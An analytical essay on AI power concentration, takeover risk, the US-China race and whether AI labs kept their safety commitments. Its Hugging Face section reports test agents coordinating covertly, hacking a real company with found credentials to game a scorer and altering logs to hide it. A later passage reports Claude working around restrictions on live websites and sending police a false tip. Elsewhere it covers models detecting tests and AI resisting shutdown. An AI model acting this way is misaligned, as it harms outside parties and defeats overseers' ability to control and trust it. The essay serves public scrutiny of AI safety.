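Critics doubt that AI will replace staff so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AI will lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy", and say the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence comes from 1990s science fiction. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, said that five or ten years ago, people who believed AI would displace humans would have expected systems as capable as today's to cause much more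 joblessness than they have.

These are good reasons to expect that automating whole governments will be slow, but a coup requires much less. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and Yoon needed only a few hundred obedient soldiers for one night.

Forethought believes countermeasures could make the risk very low. Developers could train models to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers. The risk is much higher if a single project is far ahead, because nobody else has AI good enough to detect or resist what its leaders do. A long lead might help a careful company make its AI safe, but it would also remove one of the main checks on that company.

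### Cruel leaders and permanent rule

A leader's character matters more when fewer people can say no. In a 2005 paper, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. Because such deaths come at roughly random times, a change in the economy afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They found that leaders had a strong effect on economic growth in autocracies, especially those with few limits on the ruler's power, but not in democracies. If AI removes the remaining limits on rulers, the effect should grow.

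In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, two researchers who work on reducing extreme suffering, examined the worst case, in which malevolent people gain power. They define malevolent people as those high in psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism, and their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such people may seek power more eagerly than others and take it more ruthlessly, and many are good at hiding these traits. Althaus and Baumann recommend research into tests of malevolence that a candidate for high office cannot fake.

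The concern that cruel people could control powerful AI doesn't depend on being able to diagnose them. Diagnosing dead dictators is guesswork, and a government could abuse a personality test to exclude its opponents. A safety index doesn't measure cruelty, so a company could score well by testing its models thoroughly even if its chief executive were unfit to have power over anyone.

Cruel regimes have usually ended, if only because rulers die. Mao died in 1976, and within a few years his successors had abandoned much of his economic policy. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could make a regime permanent. It could store a detailed record of a ruler's goals, keep copies in many places and correct any errors in them. AI officials could then pursue those goals for millions of years without ageing or changing their minds, as long as no outside power could overthrow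 them.

Computers already make exact copies, so the doubtful part is whether a dictator could dominate every other country, leaving no outside power. Forethought thinks this is possible if AI advances fast enough to give one country an extreme advantage. A coup there could then decide who rules the world, and nobody could later correct a bad choice of leader.

People could also lose their influence without a tyrant taking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and companies have served people's interests reasonably well because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or content. Leaders who insist on keeping humans involved would lose ground to those who don't. If this is right, a leader's good character offers less protection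 than it seems to, because competition can remove the leader or force them to make the same decisions as their rivals.

### If nobody can control it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, it will kill everyone, including the builder.

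Their reasoning starts with how developers train AI, which is by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. Developers don't write the model's goals line by line, and they can't read its goals from those numbers. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour later. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants now buy sweeteners that contain no energy.

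A superintelligence would have reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, whatever its goals were. If those goals were largely an accident of training, keeping people alive and free would probably not be the best way to achieve them. People would lose a conflict with a much more intelligent opponent. Yudkowsky and Soares also stress that developers can practise on weaker systems that are unable to take over, but their methods then have to work the first time on a system that is able to.

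Critics reply that training is far less blind than evolution. Developers choose the examples, look at the results and retrain a model that misbehaves, and today's models mostly do what people ask. This is real evidence, but it is becoming harder to interpret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the most capable models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave differently when they can.

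Another reply is that AI improves in steps, so developers can use trustworthy systems to study and police the next ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak favours a version of this. Barak wants well-behaved AI to stay far enough ahead of misbehaving AI to prevent the latter from endangering the world. But Barak also thinks that people would quickly lose control on the current path, and doesn't know a good way to limit the speed of progress.

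Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. That still seems right. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think that controlling superintelligence will be difficult, but not enough to justify near-certainty that everyone would die.

Some of the people at Anthropic trying to solve the problem are also worried. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence when he said the company had no plan yet. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, added that senior employees are generally the most concerned.

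If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the argument that careful developers should build AI fails. A developer's character would then matter only because a scrupulous one might accept the evidence and stop, while a ruthless one might ignore it. But stopping would save nobody unless every other developer stopped too.

### Control and character together

A view between these two is that a developer's care affects the odds that anyone keeps control of the AI, and the controller's character affects what happens if someone does. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes a careful developer has a 60% chance of keeping control and a careless one has a 40% chance, while a decent controller has a 90% chance of using the power well and a ruthless one has a 30% chance.

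| Developer | AI escapes control | Someone controls it and uses it badly | Someone controls it and uses it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and decent | 40% | 6% | 54% |
| Careless but decent | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Careful but ruthless | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Careless and ruthless | 60% | 28% | 12% |

In this example, care and character both matter, but character matters more. If controlling AI is nearly impossible, the difference between developers almost disappears. If the chances of control were 3% and 2% instead of 60% and 40%, the best developer would produce a good outcome 2.7% of the time and the worst 0.6%.

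The careful but ruthless developer is the most troubling case. Its care makes the AI less likely to escape human control but raises the chance of tyranny from 28% to 42%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a potentially permanent tyranny is better than losing control to AI. The same question applies to a repressive government with excellent engineers.

Rendall and colleagues hold a version of the moderate view. In a paper published in October 2026, they warn that catastrophe could come from a malevolent actor or from one that simply fails to align its AI. They apply this warning to a race between America and China, which they think carries three risks.

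America could lose the race, or the race could start a war. Nobody can count AI systems the way spies count missiles, so each government might think itself stronger and expect to win. A government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might attack before the gap became permanent. Rendall and colleagues consider this less likely as long as leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think both countries' nuclear weapons also make it less likely, but note that America risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

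The third risk is that AI escapes everyone's control, which becomes more likely if racing developers neglect safety, and winning the race does not protect against it. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race because a healthy lead could give it time for safety work, and that it could then use its position to set up an international safety regime.

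Rendall and colleagues object that China might act before this happens. An American monopoly could also empower dictators inside America. And the plan needs a government that cares about alignment, but the Trump administration announced that it wanted "global AI dominance" and showed little interest in whether superintelligence would be aligned.

They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public behaviour. China could have a secret project, but its public behaviour undermines the claim that such a race is an established fact. If American leaders act as though China is already racing, it may feel it has to.

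One suggestion is that countries share methods of keeping superintelligence under control, even with their rivals, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of it. During the Cold War, America shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If alignment methods spread in the same way, a careful developer could make it more likely that superintelligence stays under control even if someone else builds it first, but it would have no similar way to influence the winner's character.

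### What would a Chinese lead mean?

Amodei applies the argument about character to countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage from his September essay that gives two reasons for his warning about a Chinese lead. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The second is that if those projects avoided the risks, China could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

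The first reason gives American companies too much credit, as the attack on Hugging Face and the weakness of xAI's safeguards show.

The second reason raises the question of what counts as a lead. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that Amodei hasn't shown how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination. One country could have the AI model that is best at mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories. To dominate with drones, a country must also find the minerals, build the factories and organise the military units. A lead matters when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons by hacking, and that lasts beyond the next model release.

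Others share these doubts. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between America and China. In their view, America may be narrowly ahead in the race to build AI that can outthink the smartest people, but is in a much weaker position in the others, which include putting AI to use in the economy and national security. According to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, neither country is likely to keep a lead big enough to spread its values around the world unchallenged.

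Amodei's fear makes more sense if AI speeds up its own development. People who expect this often talk of a "decisive strategic advantage". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a technological advantage big enough for complete world domination. If AI made research four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace. Forethought adds that a leader could prolong such an advantage by buying more chips or sabotaging its rivals. Factories and armies would still take time to build, so even a large lead in software might not bring quick victory in a war.

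Bauschard also sees a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, yet when he writes about China he treats the same AI as a tool that a nation can control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant. The charge of contradiction goes a little too far, because Amodei's two reasons cover both possibilities: China might lose control of its AI, or it might keep control and use it. But the question about the United States is fair, because the more powerful AI has to be for a Chinese lead to mean domination, the harder it will be for either country to control.

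A big American lead could also be dangerous. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to building AI that matched human abilities, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting.

None of these objections shows that it doesn't matter which government leads. In Xinjiang, Chinese police used a system that combined data from many sources and flagged people for investigation, during a campaign in which the government detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims by most estimates. The Chinese government might not use AI to conquer other countries, but it has shown how it would use AI at home. Its leaders face no competitive elections or independent courts, and in 2018 China abolished presidential term limits.

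### Abuse by a democracy or a company

On this view, America's main advantage is its elections, courts and free press, which can correct or remove a bad leader. Forethought's report describes how AI could defeat such safeguards and concludes that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. An American lead therefore protects people only as long as American institutions keep control of the people who run the AI.

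The armed forces already need fewer people for some decisions. Fortune (2026) describes a Washington Post report that the American military used Maven, which by then included Anthropic's Claude, to choose and rank targets in Iran. Planning that once took weeks happened almost in real time. This speed can have legitimate military value, but it leaves less time to question a target, and there are probably fewer people involved who could do so.

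The government has also shown that it can stop a company from releasing a model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that America still had no clear answer to who should make such a decision, what evidence should justify it, or how the public would know it was right. Without such rules, the government could use this power to stop a dangerous model or to punish a company that had angered the president.

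Companies face fewer checks than democratic governments. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and in some companies shareholders can't either. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he proposed giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Although Meta would profit from supplying it, the idea has some merit. Forethought also wants several independent groups to have access to the best systems, but not everyone, because wide access to the most dangerous abilities would also help terrorists.

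### Should authority ever pass to AI itself?

In November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether people should stay in charge at all. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a view, which unnamed sources called common inside Anthropic, that humanity will hand some authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. The reasoning is that if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

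Mills connected this view to Amodei's remarks. In February, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An old company slide that a lawsuit made public described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

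Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to do so. Amodei wrote that letting AI govern would be "a terrible idea" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. For such tasks, he thinks more automation is often desirable. He would accept limits on using AI to build more advanced AI without enough human supervision, and on automation that destroys jobs too quickly. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

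Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since "life-critical" decisions could mean driving or medicine. An economy in which AI decides what people deserve is much closer to government, though he offered it only as a possibility. His denial also does not settle what Anthropic's employees think, which was the main subject of the report.

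Amodei's rivals took the opportunity to present themselves as defenders of humanity. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and, like Amodei, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans. The companies all sell systems that take over more and more human work, so it is hard to find a practical difference between their positions.

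The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that Amodei's own project is undemocratic, because nobody voted for machines that would replace people and nobody would if they had the chance. The same argument applies equally to OpenAI, Meta and Google.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a lecture at Harvard, gave the disputed view its best-known name. Ball writes in it for himself, not for OpenAI. He told the Harvard audience that many people in the industry expect AI to take charge of companies and governments because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he despised this consensus, but admitted that if companies run by AI began to outcompete those run by people, many of the foundations of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

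Some AI developers seem resigned to permanent rule by AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who called such rule "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. He was most afraid that everyone might die.

Mowshowitz believes Amodei's denial is sincere and matches his earlier statements, but thinks it doesn't solve the problem. In his view, nobody at the leading companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence. The only alternative he knows of that is no worse than handing over control is not to build superintelligence.

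Calls for human control also don't specify which humans should have it. An AI that obeys every order from its legal commander is under human control, but it is also what someone planning a coup would want. Forethought would like military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal, as the soldiers in Seoul in effect did. This would give machines a small but important share of authority, and it would work only if their developers had trained them to recognise which orders to refuse.

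## Do careful developers stay careful while they compete?

The race models predict that developers give up precautions when their rivals are close and winning matters a lot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all made public promises when the race was less intense, so their later conduct is a fair test of that prediction.

### OpenAI and its nonprofit

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI worried in its 2018 charter about a race that left no time for safety. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of coming close. OpenAI has never announced that any rival met this test, and it still competes with Anthropic, which scores higher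 on safety.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, because it needed billions of dollars for computing power. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's leader but could not uphold its decision against opposition from staff and investors.

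In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, saying that it again needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company and the power to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit therefore keeps formal control, but OpenAI might have ended that control if the two states had not become involved.

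In July 2023 OpenAI also promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team had never received its share. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI also disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

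### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, OpenAI wrote, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company would first have to confirm the rival's release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

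The summary in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is blunter: "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line soon afterward.

The clause makes some sense, because strict safeguards on OpenAI's models prevent less harm if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model. But being more protective than the worst rival may not require much, given how little FAR.AI needed to defeat Grok's safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

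Google and Anthropic left themselves similar room to loosen their standards. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". A safety minimum that falls when a rival behaves badly is much less reassuring than the firm one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and one reckless release could loosen standards at several companies.

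Google published that framework on the same day it dropped its pledge on weapons. Its 2018 principles had ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles instead promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

Demis Hassabis, one of the two executives who explained the change, co-founded DeepMind. When Google bought the company in 2014, its founders obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In 2025 Hassabis and his colleague justified military work by arguing that democracies need to lead in AI, which is the argument about unscrupulous rivals applied to countries. Google can still do such work carefully, but the change shows how a developer can use that argument to justify dropping a promise.

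### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. According to PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Later versions of the policy changed its terms.

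| Version | Date | What Anthropic wrote or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind, but might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Its level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at that level |
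| 3.0 | February 2026 | It dropped the commitment to pause |

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, politicians had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest safety standards alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

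In other statements, Anthropic was more open about its rivals. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" as well as weak regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress towards them. It promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

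Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic might therefore have no duty to stop in a close race, which is where the models predict the most corner-cutting.

The old policy led Anthropic to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. But the policy also called for a pause when safety became too difficult to achieve at full speed, and Anthropic dropped that commitment when it saw such a situation coming. By 8 July, it had revised the policy four more times.

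In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but some employees had assured outsiders that the policy was binding. Those assurances meant little if Anthropic could cancel the commitment before it became hard to keep.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he would favour a worldwide pause if everyone agreed with him about the risks. Since they didn't, he supported company policies that would establish the conditions for a pause, which he thought more people could agree on. He thought stricter regulation would still be necessary. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, disclosed that he was married to its president. His plan needed companies to keep to their conditions until governments made them law, but Anthropic stopped keeping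 to its own before that happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more experimental model, without the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later found. Some of the problems were so hard that their designers thought they might be impossible. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can.

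The agents discovered they could use a file-sharing system as a message board. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that sent 70,000 messages there. 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among the hardest 22%. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem without solving it as intended.

They still had to get the automatic scorer to accept those answers as earned. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. One agent found login credentials and designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of others used the method within hours. Some agents altered the records of their own actions to hide the cheating.

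OpenAI didn't notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe. It traced the attack to its own agents after an internal alert on 19 July, and took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains part of the failure. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every test in which models used tools. Its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it monitors, and a company in a race has a reason to put off that expense until something goes wrong. The episode is good evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI admits that earlier signs could have triggered a faster response. It is weaker evidence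 that competition was the cause, because nothing published shows that OpenAI turned down better monitoring to save time or money.

Anthropic's record is better but not clean. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had also breached real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Yet in August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

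That confidence was premature. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

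### A pause under pressure

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can slow down in a close race. It paused one training stage for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and it put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

The attack was only one of the reasons. On 7 August OpenAI had concluded that Astra, a model that took no part in the attack, might have "Critical" hacking ability, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many Astra projects but let others continue under stricter security.

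OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it first thought the model might be that dangerous. That is very little time to design and test a new class of safeguards, even for a company willing to delay other work.

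That Sunday, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, the company revealed that it already had a more powerful model than Astra. Pachocki may well have been sincere. His warning and OpenAI's continued progress are consistent with a race in which people see the danger but don't think they can stop alone.

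A company's written promise has been a poor guide to whether it will slow down. OpenAI paused only some of its work, although its framework called for a halt. Anthropic began a six-week delay in training nine months after abandoning its commitment to pause.

### Firing researchers and admitting inspectors

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

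The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the three dismissed employees broke a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals could make their former colleagues more cautious about speaking to an outside evaluator. This matters because companies now cite such evaluators when arguing that they can be trusted.

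In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators with nearly the access of an employee. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

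Karpf doubts that this will work. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and can punish them severely, whereas Anthropic can withdraw its invitation. He also asks who pays the evaluators. If they earn much less than the engineers at the next desk, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company, and if the AI industry pays them similar salaries, they are hardly independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

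METR has published findings that embarrass Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR is more independent than Karpf's comparison with Enron's auditor suggests. But it cannot stop a training run, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Competition therefore limits what the public can learn even when an evaluator does its job well.

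### How a race to the top is meant to work

In Amodei's account of the race to the top, a leading company shows that a precaution is practical, and rivals copy it to compete for the same staff and customers, even if they don't care about safety themselves.

Hiring is Amodei's main example. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists can have a similar effect. Publishing methods also makes them easier to copy, since rivals don't have to invent them.

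Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to seem like a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much those practices matter. This could still make rivals safer, at least until they found out. Amodei also relies only on his own recollection and gives no examples that outsiders can check.

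Safety policies are a better test. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google took eight. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI states that two of its reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and it credits Meta with helping to inform its criteria for choosing risks. Both are clear cases of influence, and Meta's shows that a company with a weaker safety record can influence one with a stronger record.

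Governments also pushed companies to publish safety policies. Britain asked leading companies to do so before its AI summit in November 2023. Google published its policy a few days before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish one. Meta and xAI published theirs within about a week of the deadline, a summit in Paris in February 2025. Competition for staff and customers would not explain this timing.

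Companies made some of the later changes in response to law. OpenAI wrote a separate governance framework to show how it complies with California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The causes overlap, because early company policies helped to shape these laws. A race to the top may help most by showing legislators that a rule is workable. Once the rule becomes law, companies that don't care about their reputation have to follow it too.

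Companies can also adopt the same precaution because they face the same danger. Anthropic activated its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step for a new product in July. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but both companies' models were reaching a level where such protections made sense.

The spread of embedded evaluators also has several possible causes. OpenAI announced its programme two months after Amodei's commitment, which fits his theory. But OpenAI had already given METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of its agents' work so they could investigate the Hugging Face attack, and the White House had encouraged steps like Anthropic's across the industry. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the attack and the White House's encouragement might have produced the same result without it.

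However, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires. A company can sincerely welcome evaluators it chooses while resisting any it would have no power to dismiss.

Rivals can also follow a developer that weakens its safety commitments. When Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make one. The companies Anthropic hopes to make more careful also watch how careful it thinks it can be while still competing.

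### Does a careful company speed everyone up?

A careful company that builds leading models pushes its rivals to catch up. Amodei accepts this, writing that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind and better for one in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Responding to that admission, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic takes part in two races, one to build superintelligence and one to improve safety, and draws its rivals into both. Because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", he sees faster progress as a serious harm to accept in exchange for spreading them. If Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place, it would not need to lead.

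The release of ChatGPT suggests that a careful company can speed up a race without releasing anything. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT that November partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT's success then alarmed Google, which rushed to produce its own chatbot. OpenAI would probably have released one within about a year anyway, and Google already had one in development, so Anthropic may have sped up the race by only months.

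Anthropic later became less hesitant. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many published tests. Some outsiders believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier forward, though many employees denied this. By the autumn of 2026 the company was often in the lead, so it almost certainly influences the pace of AI development more than it did in 2022.

Nobody has measured whether this effect outweighs the benefits. But if rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety practices, they can also react to its products, and failing to match a product usually hurts a company more than failing to match a safety practice. A race to the top is most useful when the practices it spreads greatly reduce the danger. A new safety framework that a company can rewrite at will is unlikely to make up for several months of faster progress.

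### Should the leader set the pace?

Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. They would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. He would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm their products do.

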